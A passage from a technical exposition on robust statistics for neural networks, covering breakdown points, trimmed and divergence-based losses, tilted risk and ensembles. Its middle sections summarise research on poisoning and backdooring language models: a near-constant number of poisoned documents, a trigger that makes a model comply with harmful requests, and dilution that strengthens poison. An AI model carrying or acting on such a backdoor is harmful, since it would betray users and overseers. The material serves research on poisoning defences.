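The answer depends heavily on $\mathcal R$. Lecué and Lerasle mostly set it near the smallest error that any method could guarantee on clean data. For a linear model with $d$ coefficients and noise variance $\sigma^2$, their estimator then tolerates on the order of $\sigma^2 d$ outliers, regardless of sample size. With $d = 20$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, that is roughly 20 bad points, whether the sample has 1,000 examples (2%) or 100,000 (0.02%). More clean data does not raise the number because it also makes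 the target stricter. Beyond this number, the estimator's error grows in proportion to the share of outliers, but the estimator does not collapse.

### Networks that fit the outliers

None of these definitions includes a method for training a network to be robust by that definition. Okuno and Yagishita show why using a robust loss, the obvious approach, is not enough.

Their main example has 100 points on a square grid. The output at each point is $\sin(2x_1)\cos(2x_2)$ plus a little noise. They replaced three of the outputs with values near 5, far above the function's maximum of 1. They then trained networks with three hidden layers of 100 units (20,601 parameters), using either Huber's loss or Tukey's biweight. With either loss, the network can produce sharp peaks at the outliers.

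A robust loss protects an estimate of a single centre because the estimate cannot be near both 10 grams and 1,000 grams, so limiting the influence of the bad entries keeps it near the good ones. But a network with 200 times as many parameters as examples can fit the outliers and the clean points exactly. Once it does, the outliers have no residuals for the loss to limit.

Trimming has the same weakness. If the loss counts only the 90 smallest of 100 squared residuals, a network that passes through all 100 points has a loss of zero, and so does a network that passes through the clean points but not the outliers. Minimizing the trimmed loss therefore doesn't favor the second network, even though it is the better solution.

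Okuno and Yagishita supply the preference by penalising functions that vary too much. They measure variation by

$$C_{k,q}(f) = \sum_i w_i \int \big|\nabla_i^{[k]} f(x)\big|^q\,dx,$$

where $\nabla_i^{[k]} f$ is a derivative of order $k$ with respect to the inputs, the weights $w_i$ add up to 1, and the integral covers a fixed, bounded region of inputs. With $k = 1$ the penalty acts on steepness and with $k = 2$ on curvature. The functional breakdown point is the smallest share $m/n$ of replaced examples that can make $C_{k,q}$ of the trained function infinite. Training minimises

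$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{h} r_{(i)}^2(\theta) + \lambda\, C_{k,q}(f_\theta),$$

the trimmed squares of the earlier section plus the penalty. Dropping an outlier now costs nothing, while fitting it adds variation.

They prove that the functional breakdown point of this method is at least $(n-h+1)/n$. The proof compares the trained function with any fixed function $f_0$ that the network can represent. If the adversary replaces at most $n-h$ examples, at least $h$ clean ones remain. The trimmed loss of $f_0$ is then no larger than its loss on those clean examples, so its whole objective is at most

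$$M_0 = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big(y_i - f_0(x_i)\big)^2 + \lambda\, C_{k,q}(f_0),$$

which contains only clean data. The trained function minimises the objective, so its own objective is at most $M_0$ too, and its variation is at most $M_0/\lambda$. For $n = 100$ and $h = 90$, the breakdown point is at least 11%.

In the experiments, combining trimming with the penalty worked better than using either alone. On the wavy function, the average squared test error was 0.187 with trimming alone, 0.356 with the penalty alone and 0.064 with both. Trimming alone left sharp peaks near the outliers, while the outliers distorted the function over the whole region when only the penalty was used. The table gives average test errors over five runs for four functions, each with 3% outliers.

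| Method | Waves | Ring | Stripes | Plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, Huber's loss | 0.124 | 0.130 | 0.498 | 0.001 |
| Network, Huber's loss | 0.634 | 1.031 | 0.488 | 0.043 |
| Network, Tukey's loss | 0.458 | 0.413 | 0.304 | 0.017 |
| Network, trimming and penalty ($k=1$) | 0.088 | 0.082 | 0.223 | 0.010 |
| Network, trimming and penalty ($k=2$) | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.119 | 0.007 |

On the waves and the ring, a linear model that cannot represent the pattern beat both networks with robust losses. The networks' results also varied a lot between runs. For Huber's loss on the waves, the standard deviation was 0.608, almost as large as the average.

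Okuno and Yagishita also tested their method on three small real datasets, raising 5% of the training outputs by two standard deviations. On the car fuel consumption dataset, their method had errors of 0.21 to 0.23, compared with 0.81 for Huber's loss and 1.13 for Tukey's. On the liver disorders dataset, a network trained by repeatedly excluding the worst-fitting examples had an error of 1.15, compared with about 1.6 for their method.

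### What finite variation leaves open

A finite $C_{k,q}$ does not guarantee accurate predictions. For $k \ge 1$, adding a constant to a function leaves its variation unchanged, so a model that predicts 1,000 everywhere has a variation of zero. The theorem also places no lower limit on $h$. With $h = 1$, it gives a breakdown point of 1, and a flat function through any single example, clean or not, minimises the objective. The constant estimator has the same problem. The experiments used $h = 90$ with ten outliers, so the trimmed loss still included at least 80 clean examples, and the loss rather than the breakdown point kept the function near the data.

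The bound $M_0/\lambda$ can also be large, since $\lambda$ was 0.001 in most of the experiments. It also applies to the exact minimum of the objective, which nobody knows how to find for a neural network. Okuno and Yagishita prove only that their algorithm comes close to a stationary point at some stage of training.

A function with small variation can still have a large error at one point, which is all an attacker targeting one particular input needs. With two inputs, $k = 1$ and $q = 2$, a function can rise to any height at a single point while adding as little as we like to $C_{k,q}$, if the peak is narrow enough. Penalising curvature ($k = 2$) prevents such peaks for two inputs, which may partly explain why it gave lower and steadier errors. With more inputs, preventing them requires higher-order derivatives or a larger $q$.

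### Failure on chosen inputs

Average error is a poor guide to this kind of attack. Lecué and Lerasle point out that if we count each mistake as 1 and each correct answer as 0, a share $\varepsilon$ of bad data changes the measured error of any classifier by at most $2\varepsilon$. The classifier with the fewest training mistakes therefore has an error on the clean examples within $4\varepsilon$ of the best possible. With 1% bad data, that is at most four percentage points. In practice, training minimises a substitute such as the logistic loss, which has no such guarantee. Four points of extra error might be tolerable if the mistakes fell at random, but the attacker may be able to choose where they fall.

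*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) defines robustness for each test input as the smallest number of training labels an attacker must change before a linear classifier can fit all the labels and also give the answer the attacker wants for that input. In a dataset of handwritten digits with thousands of training examples, changing two labels was enough to let such a classifier classify a particular 0 as a 4. The definition requires only that the classifier exists, so a given training run may not find it. The paper also shows that computing the number exactly is NP-complete, so in practice one has to settle for upper and lower bounds on large datasets.

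A backdoor is even harder to detect from average error, because the trigger almost never occurs in ordinary inputs and a backdoored model can have the same test error as a clean one. Its parameters can be finite, its function smooth and its risk unchanged, so it would not count as broken down under any definition described so far. We could fix the definition by measuring the risk on inputs that contain the trigger, but in a real attack only the attacker knows the trigger. Researchers who plant the backdoor themselves can measure how much poisoned data it takes.

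### A fixed number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of four sizes from scratch. They usually used about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, so the larger models also saw more clean text. They included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. They trained 72 models in all, including some with half or double the usual amount of text.

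The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so a set of 250 contained 420,000 poisoned tokens.

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Poisoned share with 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

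In the smallest model, 100 poisoned documents failed even though they made up 0.0014% of the training tokens, almost nine times the share that succeeded in the largest model. The claim "this model tolerates 0.001% poisoned data" would therefore be true of one model and false of another trained in the same way. If the number of poisoned documents required stays constant, the breakdown share for this behaviour tends to zero as datasets grow, as it does for the mean. This constant has a different origin from Lecué and Lerasle's, because the test of success here did not become stricter with more data.

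The same pattern held in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model with 8 billion parameters comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, but behave normally otherwise. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

The evidence covers a 22-fold range of model sizes and a few simple behaviours. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been mixed into the training data. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the safety training that commercial models later go through.

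### When dilution makes poison stronger

Extra clean data made little difference in those experiments, but in *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where it makes the poison work. They fine-tuned models on a fixed set of poisoned examples, then added clean examples of the same kind without the trigger, and measured how often the planted behaviour appeared when the trigger was present. The first two rows below are for Qwen3-8B, an open language model, and the last is for a small image classifier.

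| Planted behaviour | Poisoned examples | Share of training data, before and after | Rate with the trigger, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | 5,000 | 100% → 4.8% | 0% → 72.0% |
| Writing like a 19th-century person | 600 | 100% → 2.9% | 8.1% → 71.9% |
| Reading other digits as a 7 | 500 | 20% → 4.3% | 9.8% → 60.5% |

Without the trigger, the behaviours stayed rare or absent. Longer training does not explain the German result. Training for the same number of steps on the poisoned examples alone still produced no German, and twenty times as many poisoned examples produced at most 4%.

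In another experiment the total stayed at 970 examples, so each clean example added replaced a poisoned one. With 970 poisoned examples, 6.7% of the model's answers under the trigger were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before any fine-tuning. With 194 poisoned examples and 776 clean ones, the rate was 15.7%. In the German experiment with a fixed total of 30,000 examples, the rate was zero when all the data was clean, 58.7% when 30% was poisoned, and zero again when all of it was poisoned.

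This does not contradict the maximum-bias curve. Worst-case error can never fall as contamination rises, because an attacker who may add more examples can always make the extra ones clean. But the effect of a particular set of poisoned examples in one mixture does not reliably predict its effect in another. For example, an auditor who tested the 5,000 German examples by training a model on them alone would have found nothing.

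Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation from regression. In the poisoned examples the trigger always occurs together with the task, such as continuing a list of numbers, so a model cannot tell which of the two goes with the behaviour, and training favours the task. Clean examples show the task without the behaviour, which leaves the trigger. For clean examples that match the task exactly, their formula for the strength of the backdoor is

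$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + n_c)},$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $c$ and $a$ describe how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the trigger and to the task. With their illustrative values $c = 1{,}500$ and $a = 50$, 5,000 poisoned examples give $L = 0.03$ alone and 0.76 with 100,000 clean ones.

The formula only partly covers the limits of this effect. Clean data from unrelated tasks weakened or removed the effect. With 100,000 clean examples, the German behaviour needed about 500 poisoned ones to appear. A second language model, Gemma, learned the behaviour from about 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data, which the formula does not predict. Apart from the image classifier, the experiments were limited to fine-tuning two small language models, and none trained a model from scratch.

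When clean data is plentiful, the last term in the denominator becomes negligible and $L$ approaches $1/(1 + c/n_p)$, which depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. Souly and colleagues found the same dependence in models trained from scratch on plentiful clean text.

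## Training a single network with bounded influence

Squared error and cross-entropy, the usual training losses, both come from maximum likelihood. With either one, the loss on an observation rises without limit as its probability under the model falls, so one very improbable observation can outweigh all the others. The density power divergence, which Ayanendranath Basu and three colleagues introduced in 1998, gives a family of losses without this property. *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences* (Ghosh and Jana, 2026) applies it to networks that predict a number, in a method called rRNet.

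### From likelihood to density power divergence

For a true density $g$ and a model density $f$, the density power divergence is

$$d_\beta(g,f) = \int \Big[ f^{1+\beta} - \big(1+\tfrac1\beta\big) f^{\beta} g + \tfrac1\beta\, g^{1+\beta} \Big]\,dy, \qquad \beta > 0.$$

At $\beta = 1$ it is the squared distance between the two densities, and as $\beta$ tends to zero it becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which maximum likelihood minimises. The last term does not depend on the model. In the middle term $g$ only serves to take an average, and an average over the training examples can replace it. An example with label $y_i$ therefore contributes

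$$\int f_i^{1+\beta}\,dy - \big(1+\tfrac1\beta\big) f_i(y_i)^{\beta}$$

to the loss, where $f_i$ is the density that the model predicts for that example's label. The derivative of $f^\beta$ is $\beta f^\beta$ times the derivative of $\log f$, so each label's pull is its maximum likelihood pull multiplied by $f_i(y_i)^\beta$.

rRNet models a label as the network's output plus noise with scale $\sigma$. If the noise is normal and $s$ is the residual divided by $\sigma$, the pull is proportional to

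$$s\,e^{-\beta s^2/2}.$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, the influence peaks at about 0.86 near $s = 1.4$ and falls to about 0.01 at $s = 5$. It redescends, as with Tukey's biweight, but never falls exactly to zero. Under squared error, the influence is 5 at $s = 5$ and keeps growing with $s$.

For the centre of normal data, the formulas for M-estimators give the price of this protection.

| $\beta$ | Pull peaks at $s$ | Pull at $s=5$ | Efficiency | Gross-error sensitivity |
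|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (squared error) | never | 5 | 100% | no limit |
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 99% | 2.21 |
| 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.12 | 92% | 1.64 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.01 | 84% | 1.58 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.00002 | 65% | 1.72 |

A larger $\beta$ protects better against distant errors, but not against all errors. Beyond $\beta = 0.5$, the worst-case influence rises again because the clean data also constrain the estimate less.

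Ghosh and Jana alternate between training the network and updating the noise scale $\sigma$. They start $\sigma$ at a robust estimate based on the median distance of the residuals from their median. They then train the network for 100 passes through the data with $\sigma$ fixed, update $\sigma$ with the network fixed, and repeat. They never let $\sigma$ fall below 0.001.

### Bounded influence for wrong labels

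Ghosh and Jana prove that rRNet has bounded influence for every $\beta > 0$. When one training input is contaminated with an arbitrary label $t$, the influence on a prediction is the pull at $t$ multiplied by a factor that depends on the network and the inputs but not on $t$. The influence is therefore bounded over all $t$ because the pull has a maximum.

The theorem assumes that the clean data follow the model, so some setting of the parameters must give exactly the right function. The noise must have the same distribution at every input, with a log-concave density such as the normal or the logistic. These assumptions exclude networks too small to represent the pattern, noise whose distribution varies with the input, and heavy-tailed noise such as the Cauchy. Ghosh and Jana add that the influence stays bounded when the model is wrong, but they omit the longer proof. They also assume that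 two parameter settings compute the same function only if they differ by a known symmetry, such as swapping two hidden units, which is not true of deep linear networks.

The basic result covers wrong labels at inputs already in the training set. It extends to arbitrary inputs only if the gradient of the network's output with respect to its parameters is bounded over all inputs. In a network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative totals and the total itself otherwise, this gradient can grow in proportion to the input, so leverage points can still have unlimited influence.

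### The conditions behind 50% breakdown

A second theorem shows that rRNet has an asymptotic breakdown point of 50% for $0 < \beta \le 1$, while squared error has a breakdown point of zero. Breakdown here means that $\sigma$ or a prediction at some training input goes to infinity. The theorem again assumes that the clean data follow the model, and it also restricts the contamination.

Bad labels must make up the same share at every input, but an attacker can concentrate them on one kind of input. If that kind makes up 1% of the data, corrupting 0.6% of all examples is enough to control most of its labels.

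The theorem also assumes that each input has a distribution of labels, most of them clean. Real datasets usually have one label per input, and a flexible network can fit every label exactly, including the bad ones. Okuno and Yagishita's networks failed this way even with the biweight.

The theorem also requires the bad labels to go to infinity, so it gives no bound on the error when the wrong labels are of ordinary size.

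Finally, the bad labels must have a density $k$ for which $\int k^{1+\beta}\,dy$ is finite, so they cannot all share one exact value. A faulty scale that always returns the same reading would violate this condition. Suppose it records the four heaviest of the eleven coins as exactly 1,000 grams, and we use the loss with $\beta = 0.5$ to estimate one centre and $\sigma$. At 1,000 grams, with $\sigma$ at its floor of 0.001, the loss is about −5.5. The best fit near 10 grams has a higher loss, −1.0, so the estimate is 1,000 grams, whereas the median would stay near 10 grams even with a fifth such reading.

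Bad labels with nearly equal values cause the same failure, although the stated conditions allow them. With normal noise, $\beta = 0.5$ and 40% bad labels, fitting a distant cluster of bad labels gives a lower loss than fitting the true function if the cluster's spread is less than about a ninth of the clean noise's spread. The proof does not cover this case because it treats the overlap between the fitted model and the bad data as negligible, which is wrong when the fit moves to the cluster. The 50% figure therefore also requires that the bad labels not be much more tightly grouped than the clean ones. A floor on $\sigma$ close to the true noise level would remove most of the problem.

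Both theorems describe the exact minimiser of the loss, but Ghosh and Jana prove only that training approaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. This could be a local minimum that fits the bad data. Their proof covers plain gradient steps of a suitable size. In their experiments they used Adam, a common variant that works on small batches, and they leave its analysis to later work.

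### Why absolute error is not enough

Absolute error also limits the influence of a wrong label and is much simpler. But Werner (2022), in *Global quantitative robustness of regression feed-forward neural networks*, argues that one bad label among $n$ can break a network trained with absolute error, Huber's loss or any other unbounded loss whose slope does not fall back to zero. A network breaks down, in this sense, if its weights would grow without limit under endless training. A label at infinity pushes the weights in the same direction at every step, and clipping large gradients only makes the steps smaller. Werner rules out early stopping because a network whose training stopped before the first step would count as perfectly robust. Discarding the $n-h$ largest gradients at every step raises the breakdown point to $(n-h+1)/n$.

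The proof includes the bad label's pull on the network but omits the opposing pull of the other examples. It is convincing for a network flexible enough to fit the bad label without changing its other predictions. It can't hold for every network, because a network that only outputs a constant, trained with absolute error, computes the median of the training labels.

Bad inputs can do damage even without such flexibility. A linear model is the simplest kind of network, and in the earlier example one 600-centimetre rod made the best absolute-error line almost flat. In line with this, Ghosh and Jana cite a 2024 paper by Werner and give convex losses such as absolute error an asymptotic breakdown point of zero in regression with leverage points. For nonlinear networks, the proof in Werner's 2022 paper needs a condition on the initial weights. A huge input can push a ReLU unit's total far below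 zero, and the unit then passes on no gradient from that example.

### How rRNet performs

Ghosh and Jana compared rRNet with seven other losses on seven known functions, using 1,000 simulated datasets for each. They corrupted up to 30% of the training examples at random and measured the squared error on clean test data. The table shows the results for three of the functions at 30% corruption. "Doppler" is a curve that oscillates at a changing rate, "bumps" is a sum of three peaks in two dimensions, and the last function has seven inputs.

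| Loss | Doppler | Bumps | Seven inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.4102 | 0.2300 | 23.3 |
| Absolute error | 0.0256 | 0.2201 | 14.4 |
| Huber | 0.0667 | 0.2244 | 16.6 |
| Tukey's biweight | 0.0181 | 0.0126 | 7.2 |
| rRNet, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.3148 | 0.0913 | 19.2 |
| rRNet, $\beta = 0.3$ | 0.0140 | 0.0080 | 3.1 |
| rRNet, $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.0145 | 0.0098 | 4.0 |

For the Doppler curve, noise in the test labels alone contributes an error of 0.01, so rRNet with $\beta = 0.3$ comes close to the best possible result. Only the bumps have corrupted inputs, which lie up to ten times as far out as the real ones. Even with 10% bad data, absolute error did worse on the bumps than squared error (0.065 against 0.056), while the biweight and rRNet with $\beta = 0.1$ both stayed below 0.005. These results agree with the theory about convex losses and leverage points, and suggest that rRNet can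 resist some bad inputs that its breakdown theorem does not cover.

rRNet did not always win. On the Doppler curve with 10% bad data, the biweight had an error of 0.0130 and the best rRNet 0.0132. On clean data with seven inputs, absolute error did slightly better (2.12 against 2.16). The choice of $\beta$ matters more than these small differences. With $\beta = 0.1$, rRNet did very well on the bumps up to 20% contamination and then failed at 30%. With $\beta = 0.5$ it beat every competing loss on all seven functions at 30%, but on clean data its error on the bumps was 0.0058, compared with 0.0048 for squared error.

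Ghosh and Jana also tested rRNet on three real datasets without adding any bad data. In predicting the strength of concrete, the best rRNet had an error of 10.9, compared with 14.0 for a network trained with squared error, 11.6 with absolute error and 12.1 with the biweight. It beat the biweight by about 4% on Boston house prices and by about 1% on the noise of aircraft wing sections. These comparisons favour rRNet somewhat, because they use the best of five values of $\beta$ for rRNet but only one standard setting for the biweight. The scores also leave out the 20% of test examples with the largest errors. This is reasonable if those examples are mistakes, but it could also hide a model's failures on unusual types of concrete.

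### Classifiers with wrong labels

In a companion paper, Jana and Ghosh (2026), in *rSDNet*, adapt the approach to classifiers. Their loss comes from a larger family, the S-divergences, which has a second setting $\lambda$ and includes the density power divergence at $\lambda = 0$. If the model gives probability $p$ to the recorded label, the loss multiplies that label's cross-entropy pull by $p^B$, up to a constant, where

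$$B = \beta - \lambda(1-\beta).$$

For a label with $p = 0.01$, the factor is 0.1 when $\beta = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0$, and 0.024 when $\beta = 0.05$ and $\lambda = -0.8$.

Jana and Ghosh tested the loss on MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST clothing images and CIFAR-10 photographs. They replaced a share of the training labels with random wrong ones. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy with cross-entropy fell from 89% with clean labels to 62% with half of them wrong. The table gives test accuracy for other losses with half of the labels wrong. Generalised cross-entropy is an earlier compromise between cross-entropy and absolute error.

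| Loss | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 95.9% | 71.8% | 10.0% |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 95.1% | 83.4% | 40.7% |
| Density power divergence, $\beta = 0.5$ | 56.0% | 63.8% | 30.5% |
| rSDNet, $\beta = 0.05$, $\lambda = -0.8$ | 94.5% | 84.4% | 44.8% |

The plain density power divergence does poorly here. At $\lambda = 0$ a strong discount requires a large $\beta$, which also strengthens a term in the loss that penalises confident predictions. A negative $\lambda$ allows a strong discount with a small $\beta$, and this may explain the difference. With clean labels, the rSDNet in the table was 0.3 to 2.4 percentage points less accurate than cross-entropy.

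Training with absolute error beat every version of rSDNet on MNIST with half of the labels wrong, but networks trained this way never learned CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels wrong, a trimmed cross-entropy reached 65.1% accuracy, compared with 64.1% for the best version of rSDNet.

Jana and Ghosh also bound the increase in expected loss on clean data that wrong labels can cause. With $J$ classes and a share $\eta$ of wrong labels, the bound is proportional to

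$$\frac{\eta}{J - 1 - J\eta},$$

which stays finite until $\eta$ reaches $1 - 1/J$, or 90% for ten classes. Such a high limit is possible because the proof assumes that every wrong class is equally likely. With half of the labels wrong, the right class still has 50% of them and each of the other nine has under 6%. An attacker who turned half of the zeros into fours would produce a tie, and the bound does not apply to that kind of attack. As with rRNet, the influence of unusual inputs is bounded only if the network's gradients are.

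### Tilting the average loss

Tilted empirical risk minimisation discounts bad examples by changing how training combines the losses. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, replace the average of the losses $\ell_i$ with

$$\frac1t \log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{t\,\ell_i(\theta)}\Big).$$

The gradient is then a weighted average of the examples' gradients, with weights proportional to $e^{t\ell_i}$. A negative tilt $t$ gives less weight to examples that the model fits badly, and a positive tilt gives them more. As $t$ approaches zero, the weighted average approaches the ordinary average.

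With the loss $s^2/2$ and $t = -\beta$, minimising the tilted risk means maximising the sum of $e^{-\beta s^2/2}$. rRNet maximises the same sum for normal noise with fixed $\sigma$, so the two methods have the same solutions in that case. Tilting also works with other losses, including those for classification.

In a regression on the activity of chemical compounds, Li and colleagues replaced 20%, 40% or 80% of the labels with random numbers. Training with the tilted loss gave test errors of 1.08, 1.10 and 1.68, while Huber's loss gave 1.16, 1.78 and 4.74. A model trained only on the clean examples had errors between 1.02 and 1.07. On CIFAR-10, generalised cross-entropy was slightly more accurate than the tilted loss with 20% wrong labels (80.5% against 79.5%), but the tilted loss was more accurate with 40% and 80%.

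Li and colleagues note that tilting could cope with 80% bad labels because those labels were scattered, while the clean ones followed a common pattern. They leave deliberate attacks to future work. In the tight cluster that can break rRNet at 40%, the bad labels instead agree with each other more closely than the clean ones do. Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk*, later proved error bounds for negative tilt, including bounds for training data with outliers.

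### Rare examples and ordinary-looking poison

Choosing the sign of the tilt raises the same conflict between undoing contamination and preparing for a shift. Li and colleagues use a negative tilt to suppress errors and a positive one to improve results for groups that a model serves badly. If the groups are already labelled, training can use a negative tilt within each group and a positive one between groups. Without such labels, a method that gives less weight to errors also gives less weight to rare cases, and this applies to rRNet and rSDNet too.

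The effect on rare cases can be severe. Suppose a few correct examples follow an unusual pattern, and their labels lie five standard deviations from the network's current predictions. With $\beta = 0.5$, each has about one five-hundredth of the influence it would have under squared error. The examples therefore do little to move the network's predictions toward the pattern, and they continue to look like errors.

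As with the biweight, poisoned examples can avoid being down-weighted by resembling clean ones. With $\beta = 0.5$, about 16% of normally distributed clean labels lie farther from the prediction than the most influential wrong label. Backdoor examples can also avoid down-weighting once a flexible network has learned to respond to the trigger, because the network then fits them well and the loss gives them the same weight as clean examples.

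## Averaging, resampling and medians in ensembles

A robust loss limits how much a bad example can influence a model. An ensemble can also protect against bad examples, because each example affects only the members that train on it. The amount of protection depends on how many members train on each example and how we combine the members' predictions.

### Members trained on the same data

The simplest ensemble trains $K$ networks on one dataset with different random seeds and averages their predictions. If $T_k$ is the training rule with the $k$-th seed and $\bar T$ is the average, then

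$$\mathrm{IF}(x; \bar T, F) = \frac1K \sum_{k=1}^K \mathrm{IF}(x; T_k, F),$$

because the derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives. If a bad example raises every member's prediction by about 0.3, it also raises the average by about 0.3, whether there are five members or five thousand.

If the seeds cause independent errors with variance $\tau^2$, averaging $K$ models reduces that variance to $\tau^2/K$. A large ensemble may therefore give nearly the same answer every time someone retrains it, but still be wrong each time because of the same bad training example.

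Taking the median of the members' outputs would help if a few training runs had failed independently, but it can't correct an error that all members share. If one of the eleven coin weights is 1,000, every member that computes the mean returns 100, so the median of their outputs is also 100. Averaging a robust member with one that isn't robust can also give a poor estimate. The median of the weights is 10.1, but averaging it with the mean gives 55.

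### Bagging

Bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1994, trains each member of the ensemble on a bootstrap sample, $n$ examples drawn with replacement from the original $n$. The ensemble then averages the members' predictions. A given example is missing from a bootstrap sample with probability $(1-1/n)^n$, which is about 37% for large $n$.

Grandvalet (2004) argued in *Bagging Equalizes Influence* that these absences explain most of what bagging does. In the example of the eleven rods, one 600-centimetre entry reduced the least squares slope from 2 to 0.0007. That entry is missing from 35% of bootstrap samples. Those samples give a slope of 2 and the others a slope near zero, so the bagged slope is about 0.70. This is much better than 0.0007 but still useless for predicting weights.

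Bagging reduces the influence of a group of bad examples less than that of a single one. In an experiment with smooth curves, Grandvalet found that bagging reduced the leverage of an isolated outlier to about 63% of its original value, but the joint leverage of two neighbouring outliers only to 86%, because 86% of bootstrap samples contain at least one of the two. For $k$ such outliers, the share of samples containing at least one is about $1 - e^{-k}$, or 99% for five.

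Grandvalet also tested whether the repeated examples in bootstrap samples matter. Counting each repeated example only once hardly changed the bagged curve. Giving examples missing from a sample a small weight instead of none moved the curve closer to the unbagged one.

Bagging doesn't change a mean, because each entry appears once per bootstrap sample on average, so the bagged mean of the coins is still 100. Bagging can make a median better or worse. Grandvalet drew samples of 20 from a normal distribution in which some values had ten times the usual spread. When 5% of values had the wider spread, bagging lowered the median's variance from 0.077 to 0.068, but when 70% did, it raised the variance from 1.121 to 1.544. The bagged median gives some weight to values further from the middle, which makes it more precise on mostly clean data but less robust.

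*Trimming Stability Selection increases variable selection robustness* (Werner, 2022) gives a more extreme case. Suppose 90 of 200 examples are bad, and each of 100 ensemble members trains on a bootstrap sample of 100 examples with a method that tolerates anything below 50% bad data. The method tolerates the full dataset, which is 45% bad. Each bootstrap sample has an 82% chance of being less than 50% bad, but the chance that all 100 samples are is about two in a billion. If a member's output can be arbitrarily large, one broken member ruins the average, so bagging almost certainly destroys the original method's robustness. The median would stay bounded, because only about 18 members break.

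A classifier's probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so in an ensemble that averages 100 classifiers, one broken member can change the average by at most 0.01. Bad data can change the average substantially only if it affects many members.

### One typical example and one chosen example

For bounded predictions, Soloff, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability*, proved a guarantee that holds for any training algorithm and any dataset. Let $p$ be the probability that a given example enters a member's sample, and suppose there are so many members that the randomness of the sampling averages out. For any test input, the share $\delta$ of training examples whose removal changes the bagged prediction by more than $t$ satisfies

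$$\delta \le \frac{1}{4(n-1)\,t^2}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

When an ensemble has 1,000 training examples and each member trains on half of them, at most 25 examples can change a given prediction by more than 0.1. The proof uses the limited variation of predictions between 0 and 1 from one sample to another. Because the total is limited, only a few examples can each account for a large part of it.

Soloff and colleagues checked this with logistic regression on 500 examples with 200 inputs each. Dropping one example often changed a single model's predictions far more than the bagged model's. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) extends the theory from dropping one example to dropping several.

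The guarantee offers little protection against an attacker, who can choose one of the 25 exceptions. Soloff and colleagues show how bad an exception can be with an algorithm that memorises its training inputs and predicts 1 for them and 0 for everything else. If the attacker adds the test input to the training data, half of the members are trained on it and the bagged prediction jumps from 0 to 0.5. The algorithm still satisfies the theorem, because none of the other examples affects this prediction.

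In general, one example can change the bagged prediction by at most $p$, and the memorising algorithm shows that this limit cannot be lowered without assumptions about the algorithm. Clean examples almost never contain a backdoor trigger, so, as with the memorised input, they provide little evidence against what the model learns from the poisoned ones. If five poisoned examples carry the trigger, about 97% of the half-size samples contain at least one of them. Limiting the effect of a single chosen example to 0.01 would require training each member on only 1% of the data.

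### Small subsamples and a median

Smaller samples also allow a median to work. Suppose we fit a line to every set of five of the eleven rods. Of the 462 sets, 252 leave out the 600-centimetre entry and give a slope of exactly 2, while the other 210 give slopes near zero. The average slope is 1.09, but the median is 2.

If the clerk also enters the 5-centimetre rod as 500, only 126 of the 462 sets avoid both errors, and the median fails. With sets of three rods, 84 of the 165 sets avoid them, which is just over half, so the median is 2 again.

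For a large dataset with a share $\varepsilon$ of bad examples, a random subsample of $m$ examples is clean with probability

$$(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

At 1% contamination, the probability that a subsample is clean is about 61% for $m = 50$ and 37% for $m = 100$. With many members, the median is robust at $m = 50$ but can fail at $m = 100$ if the contaminated members err in the same direction. The largest subsample that is more likely than not to be clean shrinks quickly as contamination rises.

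| Share of bad data | Largest subsample with a clean majority |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 692 |
| 1% | 68 |
| 5% | 13 |
| 10% | 6 |

These figures assume that a single bad example can ruin a member. They also describe the average outcome over many subsamples, but with only 25 members and $m = 50$, there is a 14% chance that most members are contaminated.

A median can be badly wrong well before it breaks down, so a clean majority doesn't guarantee that it is accurate. The clean members also have only 50 examples each, and if a pattern is too complicated to learn from 50 examples, they all miss it and so does their median.

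### Median-of-means

Random subsamples overlap, so one bad example can affect many members. Median-of-means, which several researchers proposed independently in the 1980s, avoids this by using separate blocks. To estimate the mean of 1,000 numbers with 21 blocks, we shuffle the numbers, divide them into blocks of 47 or 48, and take the median of the block means.

With 21 blocks, ten bad points can spoil at most ten block means, whatever their values. At least eleven means are then clean, so the median, which is the eleventh in order of size, lies between the smallest and largest clean means. Eleven bad points can break the estimate if each falls in a different block. If an attacker cannot predict the shuffle, some bad points will usually fall in the same block, and the attacker will need about 15 on average to spoil eleven blocks.

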